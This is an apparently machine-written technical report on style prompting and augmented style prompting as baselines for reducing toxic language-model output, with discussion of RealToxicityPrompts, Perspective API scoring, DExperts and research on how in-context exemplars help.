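# Style prompting and augmented style prompting for reducing toxic language model output

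## Toxic output and what it means to steer a model by prompt

Style prompting gives a language model a piece of text and asks it, in plain words, to rewrite the text to be less toxic. Augmented style prompting makes the same request after a fixed set of worked examples. These examples show rewrites unrelated to toxicity, such as making a sentence scarier or more flowery. Neither method changes the model itself. *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prompts as a way to change text into any style a user could name. The two names came later, in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which used the prompts as baselines (simple methods to compare a new one against) in a test of toxicity reduction.

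### Where toxic output comes from

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next:

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the following token. Training adjusts the weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text.

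That objective does not distinguish civil sentences from abusive ones, and web text contains both. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much toxic text was in the training data for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and toxicity researchers still use. They ran the training documents through Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, and found that 4.3% scored as toxic. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of the same corpus. At least 4,000 of the documents had circulated on WhiteRights, a Reddit forum that Reddit later banned.

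Even a few per cent of toxic text in the training data matters, because a model can produce similar text from an ordinary opening. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The men started to", which a model may well finish with fighting and killing. When they drew one continuation from GPT-2 for each harmless opening, about 4.2% were toxic. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per harmless opening, and for 48% of the openings at least one was toxic. The two figures are roughly consistent. If every opening carried the same 4.2% risk, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic text about 66% of the time, so the lower figure suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain openings. Among the harmless-looking openings that led every model they tried to produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues noticed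 many with an opening quotation mark or the first half of a stock phrase, such as "full of". That phrase can lead to toxic text because its most likely endings on the web include a vulgar one.

The definition of toxicity is less settled than these percentages suggest. The usual working definition, from Perspective API, is a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines this with a definition by content (statements that are offensive, hateful or biased) and acknowledges that the notion is "inherently complex and subjective". The two definitions overlap but are not the same. For example, a politely worded stereotype about an ethnic group is biased but might not drive anyone away, and swearing between friends is rude in form but may not offend anyone. Most of the experiments on style prompting use Perspective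 API's definition because a machine can apply it to thousands of texts.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to carry out requests. This difference matters a great deal for any method that works by making a request of the model.

A base model treats a request as text to extend. Reif and colleagues describe a prompt that gives such a model a sentence about an ugly dress and then introduces a more positive rewrite. The model may output something like "Here are more writing tips and tricks" instead of the rewrite. This is a reasonable continuation of a web page, because a page containing the prompt's words could well offer writing advice, but it is useless as an answer.

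*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into the instruction-tuned InstructGPT. The researchers started with about 13,000 training prompts and demonstrations of good responses, many of them written by a team of 40 contractors, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. Contractors then ranked competing outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. They used the second model's score as a reward to train the first model further. This reduced toxicity modestly when the prompt asked for respectful text, with InstructGPT producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 did given the same request.

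Part of the explanation may be that instruction-tuned models are better at telling toxic text from harmless text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and the tuned versions classify them more accurately throughout. But recognising a toxic sentence is a different skill from writing a better one, so this is at most part of the explanation.

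### Training, decoding and the prompt

A developer can steer a model with next-token distribution $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ by changing the weights $\theta$, by keeping the weights and altering the probabilities the model computes, or by changing only the text $x_{<t}$ on which the model conditions.

One way to reduce toxic output is to change the model's weights through further training. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents that had scored as non-toxic, and the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic text in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%. The method works up to a point, but someone has to collect the documents and pay for the computation, then do both again for the next model.

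Altering the probabilities while the model generates text is the business of decoding-time methods. A word filter is the crudest: it sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021 and Surana and colleagues replicated, is subtler. It runs two small helper models beside the main one, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones, and combines the three:

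$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, a ratio of one quarter. At a strength of $\alpha = 1.5$, the value in the replication, the insult's weight shrinks to an eighth of what it was, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The method is slower, taking about 2 seconds per generation instead of 0.2. It also needs the full set of probabilities at every step, which a company selling a model over the internet may not provide.

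Anyone who can type text into a model can steer it with a prompt. The user states the goal in ordinary language and can quickly change it, for example from "less toxic" to "more formal". Reif and colleagues call their version label-free and training-free because it requires neither a collection of labelled texts nor any adjustment of the model.

The weakness of prompting is that it controls the output only indirectly. The word filter always blocks a listed word, but an instruction shifts the probabilities only to the extent that training has tied such wording to a certain kind of text, and it is hard to tell in advance which wording will do that. *Whispering Experts* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale by placing different instructions before the same openings. The average toxicity score was 0.385 without an instruction and 0.233 with one that described the model as positive and "always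 nice". An instruction that asked for a completion free of harmful, racist, sexist and toxic content scored 0.389, slightly worse than no instruction at all. Naming the harm does not always backfire, however, since a shorter instruction to refrain from "saying anything harmful" scored 0.293.

Researchers who use a prompt as a baseline therefore need to choose its wording carefully for the comparison to be fair. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which tests a method that intervenes inside the model, compares prompts ranging from "Do not generate toxic content" to a list of strict rules. It uses the one that gave the lowest toxicity on a separate set of openings while the text still made sense. Feng and colleagues reused Reif and colleagues' wording, with "less toxic" as the style, and did not test alternatives.

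### Zero-shot, few-shot and the case in between

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, made "few-shot" and "zero-shot" standard terms for describing prompts. In that paper, a few-shot prompt gives the model a "few demonstrations of the task" without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, only an instruction in natural language. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls these demonstrations exemplars and defines zero-shot prompting as prompting with zero exemplars.

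Style prompting is clearly zero-shot. A few-shot version would show the model several toxic sentences, each with a milder rewrite, before giving it the sentence to rewrite. Augmented style prompting is harder to classify because its prompt contains exemplars. Reif and colleagues called their method "augmented zero-shot learning" because none of the exemplars is in the target style. That label fits if the task is to make text less toxic, since no exemplar demonstrates that. But if the task is to rewrite text as requested, every exemplar is a demonstration and the method is few-shot.

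This report follows the first reading and counts augmented style prompting as zero-shot because the same set of examples serves for every style, including styles that nobody had in mind when writing the examples. Few-shot prompting requires new examples for each new style, and for toxicity that means writing or collecting abusive sentences.

Schulhoff and colleagues remark that "learning" is a misleading word for what exemplars do, since they may only specify a task that the model could already perform. On this view, the clown example helps with insults without teaching a base model anything about toxicity. It establishes that the text is a series of rewrites and that the next item should be one too, whereas in the ugly dress example the model didn't continue with a rewrite.

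The name "style prompting" has a wider and a narrower meaning. Schulhoff and colleagues use it for any prompt that specifies a style, tone or genre, so a request for "a clear and curt paragraph about llamas" would qualify, even though there is no text to rewrite. They credit this wider meaning to *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (2023), a study of how well models keep to stylistic and structural constraints. In what follows, style prompting has the narrower meaning that Feng and colleagues gave it, which is a request to rewrite a given text, with no exemplars. Reif and colleagues simply called this zero-shot prompting and used it as the baseline for their augmented version. They did not test either prompt on toxicity, though in a passage on safety they suggested that one might probe a model's limits by asking it to make a text "more racist" or "more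 incendiary".

### Continuing a text and rewriting it

Two different tasks go under the heading of toxicity reduction. Take the sentence "My neighbour is an idiot who never shuts the gate."

A continuation test cuts the sentence after "who" and lets the model finish it. "Never shuts the gate" and "turned out to be right about the roof" would be acceptable endings, but a threat or a worse insult would not. The word "idiot" stays because it is part of the opening, and the model can continue the sentence in any way as long as the new words are not toxic.

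In a rewriting test, the model receives the whole sentence and has to return a version that removes the insult but keeps the complaint, perhaps "My neighbour keeps forgetting to shut the gate." "What a lovely evening" would fail because it loses the complaint, even though it isn't toxic. Even the good version is open to dispute, since the original did not claim that the neighbour forgets, and the rewrite leaves out the opinion of the neighbour that the original expressed. Reif and colleagues, who studied rewriting, had human raters separately score how strongly the output showed the requested style, how far it preserved the meaning, and how fluent it was. They told the raters not to penalise changes of meaning that the requested style made necessary. That instruction is hard to apply to toxicity, because the contempt in a sentence is often part of what its author meant.

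Feng and colleagues mixed two tasks, continuing a text and rewriting it. They mainly studied a method that finds the words in a prompt that push a model towards toxic output and blanks them out. To test it, they had GPT-2 continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had collected from the web, generating at most 20 tokens for each. But the style prompts in the comparison present the opening as a finished text and introduce a less toxic rewrite of it. GPT-2 therefore had to rewrite an incomplete sentence, and the result was scored in the same way as continuations from other methods. The automatic scores measured toxicity, fluency and variety of wording, but not whether the meaning was preserved, so a low toxicity score could come from a faithful, milder restatement or from GPT-2 changing the subject.

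*Whispering Experts* and *A Coin Flip Per Token* use prompts that tell a model to continue a text politely, without rewriting it. Their results are evidence about how well plain requests work on a model, though they are easy to mistake for results on style prompting.

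## The two prompts and the tests of the original recipe

### The template for style prompting

Feng and colleagues used a style prompt with two parts. The first is "Here is some text:" followed by the input in curly braces. The second is "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is less toxic:" followed by an opening curly brace. The model continues from there, and the text it writes before the closing brace is the rewrite.

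Both sentences are statements, which suits a base model because a document that announces a rewrite is likely to present one next. A command like "Rewrite this politely" is a weaker cue, because on the web it may be part of a list of commands or be followed by another user's comment.

Only the words "less toxic" are specific to the task. Feng and colleagues replaced them with "positive" or "negative" to steer sentiment, and any other description would also fit. Even a small improvement makes text "less toxic". Replacing "idiot" with "fool" arguably does so, though few readers would call the resulting sentence civil.

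The braces help a program find the rewrite in the model's output. A model might reply that "a good rewrite might be to say that the dress is pretty", and a program cannot easily tell which of those words are the rewrite. Reif and colleagues considered quotation marks, other brackets and line breaks, but chose curly braces because these probably act as delimiters elsewhere in the training data and seldom occur inside an ordinary sentence. An output without valid braces scored zero in their tests. Their printed prompts stop just before the opening brace, so their models had to produce both braces, whereas Feng and colleagues supplied the first one.

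### Seven unrelated exemplars

For augmented style prompting, Reif and colleagues put seven exemplars before the request. In the first, a doctor smiles and gives a patient a lollipop, and the "more scary" version replaces the lollipop with a malicious gleam in the doctor's eye. In another, people ask loudly over the noise of a train, and in the "more intense" version they yell aggressively. A third describes a man leaving a theatre after dark, and the version "more about the movie itself" says he was disappointed by a long film. In a fourth, a man rings a bell outside a grocery store, and the version "about clowns" puts him at a circus with balloons.

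The other three inputs are only fragments. "Next to the path" becomes a place beside the Seine in a version "about France", a ringing bell gets a "more flowery" description, and a request to include the word "snow" adds snow to the bark of a tree.

These are loose rewrites, and several change the facts of the original. The version for base models contains two misspelt words, and its request about snow does not fit its sentence grammatically. Reif and colleagues remark that accuracy was high despite such grammatical slips. The fragments may be useful for toxicity tests that feed in unfinished sentence openings, because they show that an incomplete input can have an incomplete rewrite. But none of the seven rewrites makes a text milder, and the scary and intense ones add menace.

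Reif and colleagues wrote a second version of the prompt for their dialogue model. Their base model was LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and the dialogue model was LaMDA trained further on selected conversational text. The dialogue prompt imitates an exchange between two speakers. One supplies a text and requests a rewrite in a certain style, and the other replies with the rewrite in braces. The real request follows seven such pairs, and the model writes the reply. Reif and colleagues found that this version worked better for the dialogue model, and they attributed the improvement to its resemblance to the training data.

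Both methods amount to sampling from the same kind of distribution. Let $x$ be the input, $s$ the style words and $y$ the rewrite, and let each exemplar $e_i = (x_i, s_i, y_i)$ consist of an input, a style and a finished rewrite. The model then draws

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, x, s)$$

one token at a time, so that

$$P_\theta(y \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, x, s) = \prod_t P_\theta(y_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, x, s, y_{<t})$$

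Style prompting uses no exemplars ($k = 0$), and augmented style prompting uses seven ($k = 7$). In a few-shot prompt for toxicity, every $s_i$ would be "less toxic", the same as $s$, whereas in the augmented prompt no $s_i$ equals $s$. The seven exemplars add about 250 words to each request.

### What unrelated exemplars can contribute

The clown exemplar can help to remove an insult because it marks the text as a series of rewrites. One way to make this precise is to suppose that the model behaves as if it were guessing what kind of document it is in. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, write this guess as a hidden variable $h$. Adapted to rewriting, with $E$ for the set of exemplars, their formula becomes

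$$P_\theta(y \mid E, x, s) \approx \sum_h P_\theta(y \mid x, s, h)\, Q(h \mid E)$$

Here $Q(h \mid E)$ is the weight the model gives to each possible kind of document, and $P_\theta(y \mid x, s, h)$ describes what it would write in a document of that kind. Qiu and colleagues offer the formula as an abstraction that helps explain a model's behaviour, and they do not claim that the model literally computes it.

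As an invented example, suppose that a model without exemplars gives a weight of 0.75 to "this is a text followed by its rewrite" and 0.25 to "this is a page of writing advice", and that 60% of its rewrites are milder than the original. It then produces a milder rewrite 45% of the time. If the seven exemplars raise the first weight to 0.99, that figure rises to 59%, although the model has learned nothing about toxicity. More exemplars of the same kind could not raise it above 60%, because that limit depends on how the model already interprets "less toxic".

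A model can learn from the exemplars that a rewrite should follow, that it belongs between braces, and roughly how long it should be. It must have learned in training, not from the exemplars, which words are insulting and how much of a complaint to keep when removing the insult.

The two prompts could give different results for the sentence "My neighbour is an idiot who never shuts the gate." The outputs here are invented. With the plain style prompt, a base model might return "My neighbour never shuts the gate", which is a good answer. It might also copy the sentence and change "shuts" to "closes", or close the brace after two words and then advertise an online writing tool. Putting the seven exemplars first makes the advertisement less likely. The model might then write "My neighbour keeps forgetting to shut the gate", or it might write "My neighbour, lost in thought, leaves the old gate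 swinging in the evening wind." The second version contains no insult and fits the pattern of the scary doctor and the jangling bell, but it would be a strange replacement for somebody's complaint.

### How the recipe did in its first tests

Reif and colleagues first tried six styles for which no standard test existed: more descriptive, more comic, more melodramatic, containing a metaphor, and including the word "park" or the word "balloon". For each style, they took 50 sentences from stories on Reddit and had the dialogue model rewrite them. They compared the augmented prompt with the plain zero-shot prompt, with rewrites they had written themselves, and with a control in which they gave the model the seven exemplars but asked only for a "paraphrased" version. Three professional raters scored each output for style, meaning and fluency.

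The augmented prompt scored almost as well as the human writers on all three measures, and the zero-shot prompt came last on all three. The zero-shot prompt produced no valid answer in 25.4% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the augmented prompt. Answers without braces scored zero, so these failures must account for part of the gap in the ratings. Some of the failed answers were probably decent rewrites in the wrong format, because nothing in the zero-shot prompt showed the dialogue model that its own reply should have braces. Others were not rewrites; given the sentence about the ugly dress, for example, the model might return "Sounds like you are a great writer!"

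Reif and colleagues also tested the prompts on sentiment, where they could compare them with earlier systems. The task was to turn negative Yelp reviews positive and positive ones negative. In the table below, accuracy is the share of outputs that a sentiment classifier judged to have the requested sentiment. BLEU measures how much an output's word sequences overlap with those in a human rewrite of the same review, and perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the output (lower means more fluent).

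| Model | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, base | Zero-shot | 69.7 | 28.6 | 397 |
| LaMDA, base | Augmented | 79.6 | 16.1 | 173 |
| LaMDA, base | Five-shot | 83.2 | 19.8 | 240 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | Zero-shot | 59.1 | 17.6 | 138 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | Augmented | 90.6 | 10.4 | 79 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | Five-shot | 94.3 | 13.6 | 126 |
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | Augmented | 31.5 | 39.0 | 283 |
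| GPT-3 curie | Augmented | 53.0 | 48.3 | 207 |
| GPT-3 davinci (largest) | Augmented | 74.1 | 43.8 | 231 |

The five-shot prompt contained exemplars of the sentiment task itself, so it can be compared with the prompt of unrelated exemplars. On the base model, five-shot prompting beat zero-shot by 13.5 points, and the unrelated exemplars beat it by 9.9, about three quarters as much. On the dialogue model, the five-shot gain was much larger, and the unrelated exemplars achieved about nine tenths of it. Most of the benefit of exemplars in this test therefore did not depend on their being about sentiment, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the unrelated prompt had seven exemplars rather than five. Sentiment may also be an easy case, since web text is full of reviews with star ratings. "Toxic" may be less clearly defined for a model than "positive", in which case exemplars of the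 actual task would add more.

With the augmented prompt and no labelled reviews, the dialogue model matched the most accurate trained system in the comparison, which reached 90.5% accuracy.

The results for GPT-3 suggest that the recipe needs a large model. Accuracy more than doubled from the smallest version to the largest, which has 175 billion parameters. The smallest version got fewer than a third of the sentiments right but had a higher BLEU score than any LaMDA prompt, probably because it copied its input. Human rewriters of these reviews tend to change only a word or two, so an unchanged input shares most of its words with the human version. Reif and colleagues ran GPT-3 only with the augmented prompt, so their results do not show whether size matters as much without exemplars. They do suggest that the recipe would work only modestly well on GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion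 parameters. Still, when Feng and colleagues later tried both prompts on GPT-2, the augmented prompt reduced toxicity more than the plain one.

### Added content and near-copies

The rewrites were often longer than necessary. In the test of unusual styles, inputs averaged 66 characters, augmented outputs 107, and human paraphrases 82. Some styles call for extra words, but for "more descriptive" the model added far more than the human writers did. The exemplars may have encouraged the extra length. Their seven rewrites total 84 words, about 50% more than the 55 words in their inputs, and the model's outputs grew by a similar proportion (62%). Reif and colleagues did not test exemplars that kept the length constant, so this explanation is a guess.

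The low BLEU scores have a related cause. One reviewer complained that a restaurant had got worse and worse since changing hands. The human rewriter changed this to "better and better" and kept everything else, while the model wrote a new sentence about excellent service and steady improvement under the new owners. Raters scored such outputs well for meaning, and Reif and colleagues did not regard the low overlap with the human rewrites as a problem in itself. They did list invented content as a weakness of the method, but noted that it can be an advantage in creative writing. In moderation it would be a serious fault, because the rewritten comment would contain claims that the commenter never made.

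One possible remedy is to generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the original. Reif and colleagues generated sixteen candidates for each input and chose the one with the highest BLEU score against the source sentence. For the augmented prompt on the base model, overlap with the human rewrites rose from 16.1 to 49.3, but accuracy fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. For the zero-shot prompt, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 31.4%. Many of its sixteen candidates must have been near-copies that kept the old sentiment, which the selection rule favours. The same would happen with toxicity, since the closest of sixteen rewrites of the sentence about the neighbour is likely to still contain "idiot".

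Raters often judged the paraphrase control's outputs to be more melodramatic or more formal than the input, even though the prompt had requested neither. A drift towards formal language could considerably affect a toxicity test, because formal text contains less swearing. Part of any reduction from augmented style prompting might then come from rewriting itself rather than from the words "less toxic". Running the same exemplars with "paraphrased" as the style would test this, but Feng and colleagues did not include that control.

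### Sensitivity to wording

The base model's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of style words. Reif and colleagues ran the sentiment test with four pairs of adjectives in the augmented prompt. Accuracy was 76.3% for "more positive" and "more negative", 74.5% for "more cheerful" and "more miserable", 69.7% for "more optimistic" and "more pessimistic", and 62.6% for "happier" and "sadder". This spread of almost 14 points is wider than the 9.9-point gap between the zero-shot and augmented prompts on the same model, although Reif and colleagues considered the four pairs comparable. The dialogue model's accuracy varied less, from 85.8% to 90.5%.

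Some of the spread may come from the scoring. The classifier sorts texts into positive and negative, so a prompt that uses those words has an advantage, and a rewrite can be happier without being a better review. The results also contain some noise, since the base model with the augmented prompt scores 79.6% in the main results and 76.3% in the comparison of wordings, for what appears to be the same prompt. A difference of three points between two wordings is therefore too small to mean much. A difference of fourteen points is large enough to matter, and it weakens any conclusion about toxicity that rests on the single phrase "less toxic", because "more polite", "kinder" or "without insults" could do noticeably better or worse.

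Punctuation can also affect results. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the exemplars. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, could vary by up to 23% in either direction, and larger models were no more robust. Mentioning the separator in the instructions made the models less sensitive to it. Reif and colleagues did not compare their braces with other delimiters. In the later toxicity prompt, a full stop follows the style words in the exemplars, as Reif and colleagues printed them, but a colon follows them in the request that Feng and colleagues added. It is unknown whether this small mismatch affected GPT-2.

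### A slot that accepts any style

Reif and colleagues did not test toxicity, but their companion web page, *Zero Shot Arbitrary Text Style Transfer*, lists "mitigating online toxicity" as a possible application, along with writing assistance and personalised chatbots. The closest they came was a study in which 30 members of a creative writing group used a story editor built on the augmented prompt. The writers made 333 rewrite requests, including some for text "to be less diabolical" and "a little less angsty".

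Others in the group wanted their text to be "more angry" or "more violent". The template doesn't restrict $s$, so it can be used for these requests as well as the gentler ones, and for the "more racist" rewrite that Reif and colleagues mentioned. The augmented prompt may be better suited to such requests than to reducing toxicity, because two of its seven exemplars make a harmless sentence more threatening. Any safeguard has to come from the model's training or from a filter outside the prompt.

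### Do exemplars convey the format or the task?

Research on prompting since 2021 bears on whether the format explanation is right. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which exemplars help a model identify a task it could already perform, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new relation between inputs and outputs from the exemplars. The augmented prompt could help a model recognize the task of "less toxic" rewriting, but it contains no relation between toxic and mild text for the model to learn.

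Early evidence favoured recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models kept up to 95% of the gain from exemplars when the prompt contained only the inputs or only the labels, provided the format was right.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, divided the gain more finely by cause. They gave instruction-tuned models five random exemplars on nine classification datasets. Some answers became correct because the model now chose from the permitted labels, and others because it wrote the label in a form that the scoring program recognised. The rest of the gain reflected a better ability to tell one class from another. The first two causes helped on every dataset. The third was erratic, and its effect on the two hate speech datasets was negative for every model tested. Even exemplars of hateful and harmless posts therefore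 did not make the models better at recognising hate, and exemplars about trains and clowns are even less likely to.

The later method most similar to the augmented prompt was tested in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt described two tasks and placed an example of one before a question from the other. Compared with prompts without an example, LLaMA-2 7B's average accuracy slightly more than doubled (a rise of 107%), while the larger LLaMA-2 13B gained 18.6% and GPT-3.5 only 3.2%.

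The details suggest that the small model mostly learned how to present its answers. Without an exemplar, it scored 4.6% on a science test of mostly four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so most of its answers must have been unusable. An exemplar from a yes-or-no reading test raised its score to 35%.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found risks in borrowing exemplars from other tasks. A model shown a sentence labelled with parts of speech sometimes answered a sentiment question with grammatical tags. The equivalent error in augmented style prompting would be a rewrite that includes snow or a circus from the exemplars. The gains Chatterjee and colleagues reported also depended on choosing exemplars similar in content to the question. Random exemplars did much worse, sometimes reducing accuracy to zero. The seven rewriting exemplars are fixed and cannot resemble every input,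 though they are all examples of rewriting.

Newer models seem to need worked examples less. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that examples appeared to improve results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, largely because of a scoring flaw. The scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples put their answers in a box, as instructed. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, recent models did at least as well without examples in most settings. Similarly, missing braces must have caused some of the 25.4% failure rate in the original recipe. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA-2 7B still gained from examples after the scoring correction, which suggests that the examples gave them more than a format.

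Two studies separate format from ability more directly. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that process speech and other audio. A single example raised BLSP-Emo's share of correctly formatted answers from 66.8% to 98%, but task performance hardly changed with the number of examples. *LittleLearner* (2026) controlled the knowledge in a model's training data and then tested the model on mathematics problems. Without examples, it solved 34% of primary-school problems and 6% of harder ones. The model imitated the length of the examples it was given, but none of them raised its results on the harder problems to the level of its primary-school results.

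*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about dates and clock times, found that exemplars of the same task produced large gains in some models but not in others. A LLaMA model that had failed to produce usable answers without exemplars reached 36.8% accuracy with two and 42.2% with eight, though even correctly formatted answers could be wrong. None of these studies measured toxicity in rewritten text, and a rewrite has no single right answer, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

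If the analogy holds, augmented style prompting should have its clearest advantage over plain style prompting on base models, where the main risk is that the model produces no rewrite. Instruction-tuned models are already trained to follow requests. Long and colleagues found that detailed instructions helped about as much as exemplars for most of their models, and that adding exemplars to such instructions brought little further benefit. The dialogue version of LaMDA seems to be an exception because it gained more from the exemplars than the base model did, but its extra training was in conversation, where it is reasonable to respond to a sentence about an ugly dress by complimenting the user instead of rewriting it.

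Exemplars could also do some harm on models that don't need them. When Long and colleagues made the sample answers in their prompts more formal, the models' summaries and stories generally moved further from the human reference texts, which suggests that models copy the style of exemplars without being told to. Qiu and colleagues found that the wrong kind of exemplar can do more damage than an irrelevant one. In a sentiment test with 32 exemplars, replacing the exemplars' inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only mildly. Replacing them with correctly labelled sentences that all depended on a negation lowered LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9%, though the largest recent models were almost unaffected. A prompt in which people yell aggressively and doctors have malicious eyes may therefore not be neutral for a small model.

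## How toxicity and fluency are scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Tests on base models such as GPT-2 usually take their opening text from RealToxicityPrompts, score toxicity with Perspective API, and measure fluency and variety with simple formulas. All of these tools have known faults, and Perspective API closes at the end of 2026.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, and a random sample would have contained few of them, so the researchers first scored the sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0 to 1 scale. They then cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, became the opening. About 22,000 openings scored 0.5 or higher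 and count as toxic, while about 77,000 are non-toxic.

In the usual procedure, the model writes 25 continuations of each opening, each at most 20 tokens long, and the researcher scores only the new text. The model samples each token from the most likely candidates that together make up 90% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely words.

Scoring only the new text makes a low toxicity score harder to achieve with style prompting than with methods that let the model continue the text. Gehman and colleagues found that the toxicity of a sentence was usually confined to one half, so a model that continues a toxic opening can often avoid a high score by adding something clean. Style prompting requires the model to rewrite the opening, including the part with the insult, and the score rises if the insult survives.

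In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind point out that a 20-token continuation may give too little context to judge its toxicity. The limit can also cut the last word short, so "assistant" can become "ass", which sets off the scorer. When they allowed longer continuations and removed incomplete sentences, the automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

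The challenging subset contains 1,225 openings. Gehman and colleagues ran five unmodified models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on the whole dataset and kept the openings for which every model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. When they added the detoxified versions of GPT-2, 327 openings still met the condition. At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. Results on this subset show how a method handles openings already known to elicit toxic text, but they give little information about how often a model is toxic in ordinary use.

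### Three summaries that can disagree

A test with 25 continuations per opening produces a great many scores. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ for opening $i$, with $N$ openings in all. The usual summaries are

$$\text{Expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij}$$

$$\text{Toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

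$$\text{Average toxicity} = \frac{1}{25N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{25} s_{ij}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Average toxicity is the mean score of all continuations.

The scores in this table are invented. Three methods have each produced 25 continuations for two openings.

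| Method | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Expected maximum | Toxicity probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all at 0.45 | all at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 |
| B | all at 0.60 | all at 0.10 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.35 |
| C | 24 at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 24 at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.09 |

Each method scores best on a different measure. Method A has the lowest toxicity probability because all its texts score just under the threshold. Method B has the lowest expected maximum, and method C has by far the lowest average. For a product that shows a user one reply, C is probably the best of the three because 48 of its 50 texts are clean, even though it scores worst on both measures that use the maximum.

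Expected maximum toxicity also depends on how many texts the researcher samples. With no opening to continue, GPT-2 scored 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Scores from studies that sampled different numbers of texts are therefore not comparable, even if the studies use the same name for the measure.

### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API scores a text from 0 to 1 on each attribute a researcher requests. A passage of the service's documentation, quoted in a question on GitHub, describes the score as a probability and says that 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Welbl and colleagues explain that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5, because the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic rather than the severity of the toxicity.

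Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six attributes besides the main toxicity score: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for querying the service, defines an identity attack as targeting someone because of their identity, a threat as describing an intention to inflict pain or violence, and profanity as swear words and other obscene language. Friendly swearing raises the severe toxicity score much less than the main score. The attributes overlap, so a method that only removes swear words can improve several scores at once.

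Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective API score can be read as the literal probability that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues thought it could, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model so that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection of texts.

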